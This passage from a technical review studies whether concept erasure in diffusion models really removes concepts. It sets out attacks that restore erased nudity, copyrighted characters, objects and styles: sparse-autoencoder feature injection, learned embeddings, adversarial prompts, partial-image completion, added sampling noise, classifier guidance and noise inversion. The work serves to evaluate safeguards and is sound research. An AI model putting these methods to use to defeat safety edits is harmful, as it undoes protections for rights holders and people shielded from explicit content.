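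A denoiser layer produces one activation vector for each position in the picture, and the autoencoder processes each vector separately, as in *CASL* (2026). For a vector $x$ it computes

$$z=\text{TopK}\left(\text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\right)\right),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The vector $z$ holds the feature activations and is several times as long as $x$. ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and TopK keeps only the largest few dozen of the rest. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights and biases to bring the reconstruction $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible. *CASL* penalizes the size of $z$ instead of capping the number of active features. Standard training uses no labels, so researchers find out afterwards which features respond to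 cats.

### Building a cat direction

SAE-Audit compares activations from prompts that differ only in the target, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same prompt with a dog. Both prompts describe a photo of an animal in a city, so the difference in activations should reflect what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

The procedure first checks that the edit worked. A combination of prompt and starting noise qualifies if the original model draws a cat for the cat prompt and none for the dog prompt, and the edited model draws no cat for the cat prompt. Shi and colleagues tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 13 concepts: four objects, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters and logos, and nudity. In 21% of candidate cases, the original model drew the concept correctly and the edited model still drew it, so there was nothing to recover. Eleven of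 the 78 combinations of concept and method had too few usable cases, so the study covers the other 67.

Next comes the choice of layers. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the original model's average activations for a cat prompt and for its dog counterpart. Two rules rank the denoiser's 38 blocks:

$$\text{consistency}=\frac{\|\text{mean}(\delta)\|}{\|\text{std}(\delta)\|},\qquad \text{relative size}=\frac{\|\text{mean}(\delta)\|}{\text{mean}\,\|\bar h_{\text{dog}}\|}.$$

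The first rule favours blocks where the difference is similar across scenes and starting noises, and the second favours blocks where the difference is large compared with the activations $\bar h_{\text{dog}}$ for dog prompts. Each rule selects three blocks, and the rest of the procedure runs separately for each rule. The two rules never selected the same three blocks.

For each selected block, Shi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder only on activations from the original model. They then use it to encode the activations of both models, so that a given feature number refers to the same direction before and after the edit.

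The scoring looks for features that distinguished cats from dogs in the original model and no longer do so in the edited one. For feature $i$, let $\mu_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $\mu_i^{\text{edit}}$ be the average differences between its activation for cat prompts and for dog prompts in the two models, and let $s_i$ be the standard deviation of that difference in the original model. Specificity $A_i$ and persistence $R_i$ are

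$$A_i=\frac{|\mu_i^{\text{orig}}|}{s_i+\varepsilon},\qquad R_i=\text{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\frac{\text{sign}(\mu_i^{\text{orig}})\,\mu_i^{\text{edit}}}{|\mu_i^{\text{orig}}|+\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the clip limits $R_i$ to values between 0 and 1. The method ranks features by $A_i(1-R_i)$ and keeps the ten best in each block.

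Suppose a feature averages 3.0 for cats and 1.0 for dogs in the original model, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference is 2.0, and the specificity is 2.0/0.5 = 4. If the edited model gives 1.3 for cats and 1.0 for dogs, persistence is 0.3/2.0 = 0.15, and the score is 3.4. If the difference had stayed at 1.8, persistence would be 0.9 and the score only 0.4. A feature that averages 3.0 for both animals in the edited model would have a persistence of zero, although it is as active for cats as before. The formula therefore measures whether the feature still distinguishes cats from dogs, not whether it is still active.

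The last step adds the selected features to the edited model while it generates. Let $\pi$ be a vector that contains $\mu_i^{\text{orig}}$ for the selected features and zero for all others. The method encodes an activation $h$ as $z$, adds $\alpha\pi$, decodes the result, and adds back whatever part of $h$ the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Ignoring a rescaling of the channels, this gives

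$$h'=\left[W_{\text{dec}}(z+\alpha\pi)+b\right]+\left[h-W_{\text{dec}}\,z-b\right]=h+\alpha\,W_{\text{dec}}\,\pi .$$

Everything that depends on the current picture cancels out except $h$ itself. With the rescaling included, the formula is

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\sigma\odot\left(W_{\text{dec}}\,\pi\right),$$

where $\sigma$ holds the typical spread of each channel and $\odot$ multiplies component by component. So each of the three blocks receives one fixed vector, the same at every position, at every sampling step and for every prompt. The strength $\alpha$ is the value that gave the highest average detector score on a separate set of scenes.

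As a control, Shi and colleagues put the same values on an equal number of other, randomly chosen features at the same strength. They count a combination as recovered if the selected features give significantly higher detector scores than the random ones and a recovery rate at least 20 percentage points higher.

### Recovery across concepts and methods

The consistency rule led to recovery in 22 of the 67 combinations, and the relative size rule in 37. Taking the better result for each combination brings the total to 40. This includes 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted concepts. All five recovered style combinations involve Georges Seurat, who painted in small dots.

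The choice of layers can determine whether the concept returns, as these recovery rates for three of the six methods show. Adding random features never gave a recovery rate above 8% in these tests.

| Concept | Layer rule | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Consistency | 53% | 10% | 76% |
| Cat | Relative size | 74% | 6% | 68% |
| Truck | Consistency | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| Truck | Relative size | 96% | 79% | 62% |
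| Van Gogh | Consistency | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Van Gogh | Relative size | 12% | 0% | 15% |
| Seurat | Consistency | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Seurat | Relative size | 94% | 55% | 78% |

After UCE erases trucks, adding their features back at one set of layers restores trucks in most images, but at the other set they still look completely erased. For Van Gogh's style, erased with ESD-x, Shi and colleagues also copied the original model's activations into the blocks chosen by the consistency rule at every sampling step. The style still didn't return, although a token embedding learned from pictures brought it back in every test image. The failure at those blocks is therefore weak evidence that the model lost the style.

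At the consistency rule's blocks, adding the features that the edit had weakened gave an average recovery rate of 22%, compared with 4% for features whose difference survived the edit and 2% for random features. This fits the idea that an edit blocks a concept by weakening certain features, and that restoring them brings the concept back.

But the persistence score mixes the edit's direct effect on the features with the effect of a changed picture. The two models start from the same noise but soon produce different pictures. Once the edited model is drawing an empty street, its cat features are weak partly because the picture contains no cat. For cats and UCE, Shi and colleagues checked for a direct effect by giving both models the same noisy picture and prompt. The features they had selected before were still much weaker in the edited model, with median persistence between 0.03 and 0.13,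 so the edit does affect them directly. However, when they ranked all features again under these conditions, only two, two and four of the ten features selected in each of the three blocks reappeared. They did not test whether the new features bring cats back.

They also compared SAE-Audit with other directions at the blocks chosen by the relative size rule. SAeUron is an erasure method that suppresses sparse features, but here they used its selection rule to choose features to add. The dense mean difference is the average difference between cat and dog activations, computed without an autoencoder. The linear-probe direction comes from a classifier trained to separate the same activations.

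| Direction added | All | Objects | Styles | Copyrighted | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-Audit's features | 40% | 68% | 24% | 17% | 66% |
| Features chosen by SAeUron's rule | 35% | 62% | 22% | 20% | 21% |
| Features with the largest difference | 22% | 57% | 8% | 0% | 5% |
| Dense mean difference | 20% | 20% | 37% | 4% | 18% |
| Linear-probe direction | 5% | 7% | 8% | 1% | 6% |
| Another concept's features | 4% | 4% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
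| Random features | 2% | 4% | 1% | 1% | 5% |

The linear-probe result confirms that a direction can be good for recognising a concept but nearly useless for generating it. A classifier can use a small difference if it is consistent, even if later layers hardly respond to it. Searching through noisier sampling settings did no better, reaching 4% at its default setting.

Sparse features have the advantage except on styles. For Van Gogh, Monet and Ernst Ludwig Kirchner, the dense difference met the recovery threshold in nine of the 14 combinations, and SAE-Audit met it in none. For Van Gogh and UCE, the dense difference reached 65% and SAE-Audit reached 15%. A style probably involves many small changes across a picture, and ten features per block may capture too few of them. The resulting pictures had the brushwork but lost their composition.

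### Fur without a cat

All these rates depend on automatic detectors, which can respond to a texture or a part as if it were the whole concept. In some of the failed cat images, fur fills the frame, or a single eye and nose appear at the edge. Such images raised the cat detector's score from 0 to between 0.1 and 0.2. The cutoff of 0.25 excludes them from the recovery rate, but they still raise the average score used to choose the injection strength. Some failed truck images show box-shaped buildings and piles of wheels.

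A fixed vector may favour this kind of result because it pushes every position in the same direction and doesn't specify where an ear or a wheel should go. Bicycles are an extreme case. At the relative size rule's blocks, the recovery rate was 100% for all five methods tested, but repeated bicycle frames filled the pictures. The same detector found a person in only 1% of these pictures, although the prompts included one and the original model almost always drew one.

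To catch such cases, Shi and colleagues also tested whether the scene survives. The CLIP similarity between the injected image and the edited model's image must be at least 90% of the similarity between the original and edited models' images. Of the 40 recovered combinations, 31 also meet this criterion by a sufficient margin over random features.

The injection can preserve the scene without bringing back the right concept. All five Seurat recoveries pass, but the style detector had to choose from a list of artists and a few general labels. When Shi and colleagues added "a pointillist painting" to the list, the recovery rate fell from 94% to 19% for ESD-x and from 78% to 22% for UCE. The rate for the original model's Seurat images fell only from 88% to 75% in the ESD-x comparison and stayed at 89% in the UCE comparison. The injection had mostly brought back the dots that Seurat shares with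 other pointillists.

### Exploratory results and fresh tests

Shi and colleagues describe the main experiment as exploratory because some test results influenced its design. In a pilot, they chose the median over the mean for building the direction, then switched back to the mean after the median did worse on test images. They ran the relative size rule after seeing the consistency rule's results on the same test scenes. They also settled the scene criterion after looking at 11 of the 134 tests, and relaxed a threshold for Kirchner after seeing how many test cases qualified.

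Reporting the better of two rules inflates the total only slightly, since it adds three combinations to the relative size rule's 37. The effect of reusing the same scenes is harder to judge. The random control protects against a detector that responds to any disturbance, but not against design choices that happen to suit those scenes.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the experiment for cats erased with UCE, with everything fixed in advance. They had to rebuild the edited model and autoencoders from public weights because the earlier ones were unavailable. They used 48 combinations of new prompts and starting noises and kept all of them, including those where the original model failed to draw a recognisable cat.

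| Condition | Cats found by the detector |
|---|---|
| Original model | 21 of 48 |
| Edited model | 0 of 48 |
| Edited model with random features | 0 of 48 |
| Edited model with cat features | 7 of 48 |

The cat features clearly have an effect, but the gain of 14.6 percentage points falls short of the 20 required in the main experiment. Leaving the cases unfiltered can explain only part of the drop from the comparable rate of 76% in that experiment, because even if all seven successes were among the 21 cases that the original model passed, the success rate for those cases would be one third.

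Human ratings show a stronger recovery. Three people rated 20 images from each condition. An image passed if it had a recognisable cat, the right surroundings and the right arrangement, with at least two raters agreeing on each point. With cat features, 10 of 20 images passed, compared with 1 of 20 with random features and 16 of 20 from the original model. When only the cat was judged, the counts were 12 with cat features, 2 with random features and 18 from the original model. If these images are typical of the fresh test, the detector's cutoff was strict enough to miss many recognisable cats, so the detector may have understated the recovery. The test covers only one concept and one erasure method.

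On the same 48 cases, with the same blocks, dictionaries and strength, features chosen by the selection rule from another method, SAeUron, produced 21 cats, as many as the original model. Features chosen by SAE-Audit's ranking produced eight in this comparison. SAeUron's score compares how active a feature is on the target with how active it is on everything else, and does not account for what the edit changed. Ranking by specificity alone produced one cat, so the persistence score helped SAE-Audit, but SAeUron's rule evidently found useful features without it.

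The test on a newer model gave weaker evidence. Shi and colleagues erased the English springer, a breed of dog, from FLUX.1-schnell. The detector found springers in 26 of 48 images from the original model, six from the edited model, eight with random features added and 11 with springer features added. The three-image difference between random and springer features could easily be chance. The average detector probability was also higher with springer features, by 0.035 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.066). But random features also raised it, so part of the improvement over the edited model has nothing to do with springers. The effect on FLUX is at best small, and the evidence comes from only one concept.

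### Features as detectors and as controls

A failed injection can mean that the model has lost the concept, or that adding features is a poor way to control the model. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, give reason to suspect the second. They studied four erasure systems that push the sparse features of an unwanted object in the negative direction during generation, the opposite of what SAE-Audit does.

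The features located the object well. When Cassano and colleagues marked the positions where the object's features were unusually active, the marks gradually closed in on the object as the image formed. But adding the features back often damaged the image. At the median strength, between 19% and 84% of activation values fell outside the normal range, depending on the system. An automatic judge found visible defects, such as grey patches and ghostly outlines, in 43% to 61% of the images, compared with 1% to 2% without intervention. On a smaller sample, human judges were much stricter than the automatic judge about one system, SAEmnesia, finding defects in 90.7% of its images rather than 39.5%.

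Cassano and colleagues then used the same features only to locate the object. They replaced the activations at the marked positions with activations from unmarked positions in the same picture, so every vector came from the model itself. This reduced the share of images with defects to between 8% and 22.5%. The object disappeared about as often as before in three of the four systems and more often in the fourth. Of the judgements that expressed a preference, 95.5% favoured replacement over SAEmnesia's steering.

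The detection is also limited, because information about an object evidently spreads beyond the positions where its features are most active. With SAeUron's features, replacing only the marked positions removed the object in 49% of cases, and replacing the neighbouring positions as well raised this to 85%.

SAE-Audit seems to disturb activations less. In an earlier set of 72 tests, an average of 0.42% of activation components fell outside the edited model's usual range with injection, compared with 0.22% without it. But the two studies define the range differently, and Shi and colleagues point out that every component can stay within its range while their combination is abnormal. Their injection can also damage images. When they added cat features to a model with cats erased and prompted it for trucks, 22 of 40 images showed a truck, compared with all 40 without injection. Random features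 were almost as harmful, with trucks in 25 images. A disturbance of this size could also destroy the concept that SAE-Audit is meant to restore, so a failure to restore it is weak evidence that an edit removed anything.

### What a recovered cat says about the edited model

Success is also hard to interpret, because SAE-Audit takes its direction from the original model. Adding that direction supplies information from outside the edited model and can produce a cat even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. Shi and colleagues tested an early version on a model edited with ESD-x, using 40 dog prompts and 40 truck prompts.

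| Prompt | Condition | Prompted object present | Cat present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Edited model | 32 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Dog | With random features | 35 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Dog | With cat features | 20 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Truck | Edited model | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Truck | With random features | 25 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Truck | With cat features | 22 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The direction represents what a cat has and a dog lacks, so adding it to a dog should produce something close to a cat. Cats appeared much less often with a truck, where there is no animal to modify. The result for dogs also shows how the model could draw cats again without a surviving representation of them. A model that can draw dogs can already draw fur, eyes, four legs and a tail, and the direction may supply what distinguishes a cat.

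The dictionary also contains information about cats. In a variant of the experiment on cats and UCE, Shi and colleagues encoded and decoded the edited model's activations without adding any features. This alone brought cats back in 16% to 34% of cases, depending on how long they had trained one of the autoencoders. An autoencoder trained on the original model can only rebuild activations from that model's features, so it probably shifts altered activations back towards their old form. SAE-Audit avoids this effect by adding back the part of the activation that the autoencoder misses, but in tests without that step, researchers could easily mistake the autoencoder's contribution for the model's.

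One vector per block, repeated at every position, can't specify where the ears go or how a cat sits on a wall. In the images that passed the human test, the edited model's later layers still turned this vector into a recognisable cat in the right setting. Those layers must therefore still encode a good deal of visual knowledge, though it could be knowledge about animals in general.

For ESD-x and UCE, some of that is clear from the weights alone, because restoring the original outputs of every cross-attention layer would undo the edit. The experiment shows that a much cruder substitute, a combination of 30 features in three blocks, can sometimes be enough. ESD-u is the more interesting case because it changes the layers that have to use the added vector. With ESD-u, trucks came back in 79% of cases and the Stormtroopers from *Star Wars* in 50% when the vector was added at the blocks chosen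 by the relative size rule. Nothing came back at the blocks chosen by the consistency rule.

Adding the same direction to a model that has never seen a cat would help show how much the vector itself supplies. The bird classifiers of Jang and colleagues show why this control is needed, although drawing a cat is harder than choosing a label. Until someone runs it, characters are probably better evidence than cats, because a specific design is harder to rebuild from parts. SAE-Audit brought Spider-Man back in 55% of cases after UCE, versus 0% for random features, and most of these images also kept their scene. But some of the weaker images showed only a gloved hand in his web-shooting pose on a grey suit, and the human ratings did not cover Spider-Man.

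## Completing partial images and perturbing the sampling path

Recovery rates from different studies are hard to compare because the concepts, the edited models and the detectors all differ. Lu and colleagues removed most of these differences by applying several probes to the same edited models. Some probes search for a new input, while others keep the ordinary prompt and change the model's starting image or the path it takes to the finished picture.

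Lu and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods: UCE, ESD-x, ESD-u, gradient ascent, STEREO, the task vector method and RECE. RECE uses a closed formula like UCE, but also repeatedly looks for embeddings that would bring the concept back and removes them. They targeted ten objects, including churches, garbage trucks and French horns, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The percentages below cover only the objects, which they detected with an image classifier. For the styles, they measured CLIP similarity to a prompt naming the artist.

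| Edited model | Learned embedding | Adversarial prompt | Image finished after 10 of 50 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
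| Task vector | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

These figures come from the preprint. A third-party summary of the version Lu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025 gives the same values but omits the ten-step results.

With ordinary prompts, none of the seven models produced the target in more than 4.4% of images. The learned embeddings came from textual inversion with 100 pictures, and the adversarial prompts came from UnlearnDiff. RECE resisted adversarial prompts almost as well as gradient ascent did, but a learned embedding brought the object back in 58.2% of cases after RECE and 0.6% after gradient ascent. RECE's developers designed it to be robust, but Srivatsan and colleagues also report that it is vulnerable to this kind of search. Their own method, STEREO, resists it much better, but STEREO searches for such inputs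 during training, so the test resembles its training.

For gradient ascent, adversarial prompts worked slightly better than learned embeddings. That may be because a learned embedding has to work for many images, whereas UnlearnDiff can tailor its prompt to a single image. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), an independent comparison of erasure methods, also found that concepts that did not appear with plain prompts often reappeared with learned embeddings.

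### Finishing an image that the original model began

In this probe, the original model runs the first five or ten of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model completes the picture. The prompt still names the erased concept. If $z_t$ is the half-finished latent and $c$ the prompt, an ideal sampler draws the finished image $x$ from

$$P(x\mid z_t,c)\;\propto\;P(x)\,P(c\mid x)\,P(z_t\mid x).$$

The last factor is the probability of obtaining $z_t$ by adding noise to $x$. It depends only on the noise schedule, so the edit can't change it, and it is higher for images of churches if the original model had begun to generate one. The model should therefore still complete the church after an avoidance edit, which changes only $P(c\mid x)$, but turn the latent into something else after a destruction edit, which lowers $P(x)$. This makes the probe a fairly direct test of whether an edit causes avoidance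 or destruction.

After five steps by the original model, the UCE model completed the target in 42.7% of cases, ESD-x in 37.8%, RECE in 36.5% and ESD-u in 32.5%. The other three models did so in under 4%. In a published example, Van Gogh's style returned in the UCE model after these five steps. Five more steps by the original model barely changed the gradient ascent model's rate but raised STEREO's from 3.2% to 21.2%, more than three times its rate with learned embeddings.

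One objection is that the half-finished latent already contains the original model's work. Early steps largely settle the layout, so the edited model may receive the outline of a tower and only have to add stone and windows. In the formula, $P(z_t\mid x)$ may be so low for anything but a church that even a model with little knowledge of churches would complete one. The original model supplies more of this information with each step it runs, which could explain part of the increase for STEREO.

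The partial images from the original model can't account for the differences between methods. The gradient ascent model received them too, but it completed the target in only 3.2% of cases, compared with 62.1% for UCE, so ten steps by the original model don't force the outcome. General damage doesn't explain the gap either. Gradient ascent got 52.2% of unrelated concepts right, compared with 75.0% for UCE. If damage of that size were the only difference between the two models, gradient ascent would have completed the target in roughly 43% of cases. The gradient ascent edit must have affected the target far more than it affected the average unrelated concept.

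It is less clear how much the UCE model itself contributes to its 62.1%. Lu and colleagues redirected the target to an empty prompt, so a successfully edited model should behave much like the original model with no prompt. However, they report how often the original model produced the target only with the usual prompt (78.0%), not when completing the same images without one. If the rate without a prompt were close to 62.1%, UCE would have hardly changed how the model completes a partial image of a church.

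### Filling in a masked region

The inpainting probe gives the model a picture of the target concept with a white square over the centre and asks it to fill the gap. The square is 225 pixels wide in a 512 by 512 pixel image and covers about 19% of the area. Lu and colleagues reasoned that a model without knowledge of the concept should fill the gap incorrectly.

| Model | Target found in the whole image | CLIP similarity inside the square |
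|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.7% | 29.5 |
| UCE | 69.1% | 26.9 |
| ESD-x | 69.1% | 26.8 |
| ESD-u | 68.5% | 23.9 |
| RECE | 68.2% | 26.3 |
| Task vector | 66.8% | 25.9 |
| STEREO | 63.8% | 22.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.7% | 24.8 |

The classifier examined the whole image, 81% of which came from the original picture. It could therefore recognise a church from a steeple above the square, whatever the edited model filled in. Lu and colleagues judged that models edited with gradient ascent and STEREO filled in little or nothing meaningful, yet the classifier still found the target in more than 60% of those models' images. The visible surroundings alone probably account for a rate about that high. Classifying the pictures with the square left white would test this directly.

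The filled-in part could therefore affect accuracy only within a narrow range. The standard deviations are about two percentage points, so UCE's small advantage over the task vector method means little. These accuracies are poor evidence of surviving knowledge and can't be compared with the recovery rates from the other probes.

Measuring CLIP similarity only inside the square excludes the visible surroundings, but it ranks the models differently. ESD-u scores lower than gradient ascent on this measure, although its accuracy is close to UCE's. Scores vary by about three points around each average, as much as most edited models differ from one another. The surroundings can still raise the score, since a model with no memory of churches can extend a church's stone wall into the gap.

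The examples are more informative than the averages. After a task vector edit to remove Van Gogh's style, the model still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*, although learned embeddings rarely recovered the erased objects from models edited this way. The model can infer much of the style from the visible brushwork, but less about what belongs in the middle of that particular painting. The result suggests that the edit left some knowledge of the painting in place, though one example doesn't establish how often this happens.

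### Adding noise at every step

The sampler that Lu and colleagues normally used is deterministic, so the same prompt and starting noise always give the same picture. Their noise probe adds fresh randomness after every denoising step:

$$\tilde z_{t-1}=\left(\tilde z_t-\alpha\,\epsilon_D\right)+\eta\,\epsilon .$$

The bracketed term is the ordinary sampling step, which removes the noise $\epsilon_D$ that the denoiser predicted, scaled by $\alpha$. The last term adds new Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of strength $\eta$. If an edit only steers the path away from churches, this noise may move it back to a region where the model still generates them.

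This probe is useful because it supplies almost no information about the target. It uses no pictures of churches or activations from the original model, and it doesn't change the prompt. Even so, it raised the rate for ESD-x from 3.6% to 30.7% and for ESD-u from 1.0% to 27.7%.

However, the extra noise may not be responsible for the whole increase. Lu and colleagues generated 24 images for each prompt with different noise settings, and CLIP selected the one most similar to the target. Only that image counted. If a model produced a church in 1% of independent attempts, at least one church would turn up in 24 attempts with a probability of

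$$1-0.99^{24}\approx 21\% .$$

The same calculation for ESD-x, starting from 3.6%, gives 59%, well above the measured rate. Real attempts are not independent, because some prompts and concepts are much easier to recover than others. CLIP may also select the wrong image. But the example shows how much repeated sampling could contribute. A fair control would run the ordinary sampler from 24 different starting noises and select the best image in the same way.

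Lu and colleagues did compare the probe with two standard samplers that include a moderate amount of random noise.

| Edited model | Random DDIM sampler | DDPM sampler | Noise probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 20.6% | 20.4% | 30.7% |
| ESD-u | 13.8% | 13.0% | 27.7% |
| UCE | 18.3% | 16.9% | 21.9% |

For UCE, the added noise made only a small difference compared with these samplers. The preprint doesn't state whether the standard samplers also had 24 attempts. If they did, the table isolates the effect of stronger noise, which would be modest for UCE and larger for ESD. If they had only one, the result is more worrying for anyone who deploys an edited model, because ordinary prompts and a common sampler would bring the object back in up to a fifth of images.

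Repeated sampling weakens the claim that noise reveals the concept, but it does much less to weaken the claim that the model can still generate it. Sampling more images doesn't add anything to the model, and CLIP can only choose among images the model has already produced. Gradient ascent and STEREO also had 24 attempts and reached only 2.7% and 1.1%. The noise results are therefore among the best evidence that a model can still generate the target after UCE or either version of ESD. They don't show whether the model had stored the concept of a church or assembled one from towers and gables.

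Lu and colleagues' theoretical argument for the probe adds little. They assume that some latents still carry weak signals of the concept after the edit, and conclude that sampling with noise has a nonzero probability of producing it. But Gaussian noise gives every region of possible images some positive probability, however small, even in a model that never learned the concept, so the evidence is how often the concept returns.

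ESD-u resisted learned embeddings better than UCE did but was more vulnerable to the noise probe. This may be because ESD trains on latents along the edited model's own path, and noise takes the model to latents that this training may not have covered. UCE edits the response to the word in the same way at every latent. In one example, noise restored an erased church when neither textual inversion nor UnlearnDiff could, so even a powerful search over inputs can miss a concept that random changes to the path recover.

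### Steering with an outside classifier

The conference version adds a probe that steers the latent directly. Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate, from a noisy latent and its timestep, whether the picture contains the target. At each step, they use the classifier's gradient to move the latent in the direction that makes the target more likely. Up to the details of the sampler, the update is

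$$z_t\;\leftarrow\;z_t+s\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t}\log p_{\text{clf}}(\text{church}\mid z_t),$$

where $p_{\text{clf}}$ is the classifier's estimate, $s$ the strength of the guidance and $\sigma_t$ the current noise level. The classifier takes over the role of $P(c\mid x)$, the link that an avoidance edit has damaged. If the model's general image distribution $P(x)$ still contains churches, this outside link should be enough to reach them.

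The third-party summary of Lu and colleagues gives these recovery rates, without a figure for ESD-u:

| Edited model | Classifier guidance | With added noise |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| ESD-x | 47.8% | 73.3% |
| RECE | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Task vector | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| STEREO | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.7% | 4.1% |

Guidance and noise together brought UCE and ESD-x almost back to the original model's 78.0%. The classifier supplies a good deal of information, because it has learned what the target looks like at every noise level. But it evidently can't impose the target on every model, since it achieved almost nothing on the model erased with gradient ascent. According to the summary, the researchers also searched over 24 guidance strengths, so repeated attempts may have raised these rates too.

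After erasure with task vectors, learned embeddings and half-finished images brought the target back in only about 6% of cases, while classifier guidance did so in 30.2%. Either the edit left knowledge that the first two methods couldn't recover, or the classifier led the model to build the object from parts it could still draw.

### What takes the concept's place

Lu and colleagues also tracked what the models generated for the erased prompt as the edits grew stronger. For each concept, they generated 25 images at each edit strength and measured the distance between the average CLIP embedding of these images and that of the original model's images. With ESD-x and ESD-u, the distance soon levelled off, and the substitute images were varied. With gradient ascent and the task vector method, the distance kept growing roughly linearly, and the images tended to converge on one alternative.

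We would expect this pattern if ESD avoids the concept and the other two methods destroy it, but the shape of the curves also follows from how the methods work. ESD trains the model towards a fixed target prediction, so its output should change less and less as it approaches that target, whether or not the model retains information about what a church looks like. The other two methods have no comparable point at which the output should settle, because gradient ascent raises an error that has no upper limit, and the task vector method moves the weights further in one direction each time its strength increases.

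CLIP similarity scores for ordinary prompts weakly suggest that gradient ascent may replace the erased concept with a related one. Images generated after gradient ascent scored 24.3 against the erased concept's name, compared with 21.1 for ESD-x, even though the classifier found the concept less often after gradient ascent. But the standard deviations for these scores range from about two to five points. STEREO, which also resists most of the probes, had the lowest score, 19.6, perhaps because its training steers the model towards a chosen substitute.

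### Resistance and damage to unrelated concepts

The two models with the best overall resistance to learned embeddings, adversarial prompts and extra noise were also the most damaged. Lu and colleagues measured the damage by prompting each model for ten images of each of the twelve concepts they had not erased from it. The seven methods rank in nearly the same order by damage as by resistance to learned embeddings, with only two neighbouring pairs swapped.

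For STEREO, this contradicts Srivatsan and colleagues, who say that it resists attacks "while largely preserving utility". The disagreement may come partly from different measures of utility, but Nguyen and colleagues also found that STEREO models produced noticeably worse images than the original model.

The trade-off is less certain than it looks from the ranking, because each method is reported at only one setting. Lu and colleagues stopped gradient ascent after ten training steps for garbage trucks and English springers and after sixty for the other concepts, to limit the damage. Different stopping points would have given different combinations of resistance and damage. A proper comparison would require running each method at several strengths and comparing recovery at equal accuracy on unrelated concepts.

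The trade-off between resisting probes and preserving other concepts also varies by probe. RECE resisted adversarial prompts about as well as gradient ascent and still got 71.7% of unrelated concepts right. SuMa strongly resisted embedding searches with little harm to other images. A method can therefore resist one kind of probe well without doing heavy damage, but neither result shows that a method can resist every probe without it.

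### Improbable or forgotten

From all the probes, Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The evidence is strong for UCE and ESD-x, where the target returned under every probe that can distinguish the methods. It also favours avoidance for RECE and ESD-u, though the target returned less often. Those are four of the seven methods in the study, so "most" depends on which methods they chose to test. The task vector method and STEREO don't fit neatly into either category, because the target returned under some probes but not others.

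Gradient ascent comes closest to destroying the target concept. Apart from inpainting, where the visible surroundings largely determine the score, no probe recovered the target in more than 6.5% of cases. But the probes score only finished pictures, so they can't distinguish a denoiser that has forgotten churches from one that still recognises them but avoids generating them. Gradient ascent could produce the second kind because it rewards larger errors on pictures of the target, and a denoiser could make those errors by recognising a church and responding to it wrongly, much as the image classifiers of Gao and colleagues did after unlearning.

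## Searching for starting noise that yields the concept

Most of the probes so far use random starting noise and change something else. The starting noise is also an input, and erasure methods don't edit it. With a deterministic sampler, researchers can take a picture of a church and work out the starting noise from which an edited model would generate it.

### Running the sampler backwards

The usual deterministic sampler is called DDIM. At each step it uses the denoiser's prediction, $\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$, to estimate the clean latent $\hat z_0$, then adds the same predicted noise back in the smaller amount that suits the next step:

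$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}-\sqrt{\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_t}-1}\;\hat\epsilon,\qquad z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat\epsilon .$$

No random numbers enter after the start, so one can solve each step for the noisier latent:

$$z_t=p_t\,z_{t-1}+q_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c).$$

The numbers $p_t$ and $q_t$ depend only on the noise schedule. Inversion applies this equation repeatedly to get from a picture's latent $z_0$ to a starting noise $z_T$. This is difficult because $z_t$ appears on both sides, since the denoiser needs $z_t$ as input to predict the noise in it. The standard shortcut uses the prediction for $z_{t-1}$ instead. Each step's error is small, but the errors add up.

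### Starting noises for pictures of an erased concept

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, proposed that if a model has lost a concept, no likely starting noise should produce a good picture of it. They tested nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and six concepts, including churches, garbage trucks and Van Gogh, but didn't test every method on every concept. They inverted pictures of the erased concept to get starting noise, using the captions as prompts and refining each step several times. Then they ran the edited model forwards from that noise and compared its output with the original picture.

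They judged the likelihood of a starting noise by its negative log-likelihood under the Gaussian distribution from which samplers normally draw:

$$-\log p(z_T)=\frac{D}{2}\log 2\pi+\frac{1}{2}\|z_T\|^2 .$$

$D$ is the number of components in the latent, here 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384. Ordinary noise has a length close to 128, and its score averages about 23,250 with a standard deviation of about 91. A lower score means a higher likelihood, but it doesn't guarantee better images. The zero vector has the lowest score, about 15,000, and the model produces poor images from it because training never used such inputs.

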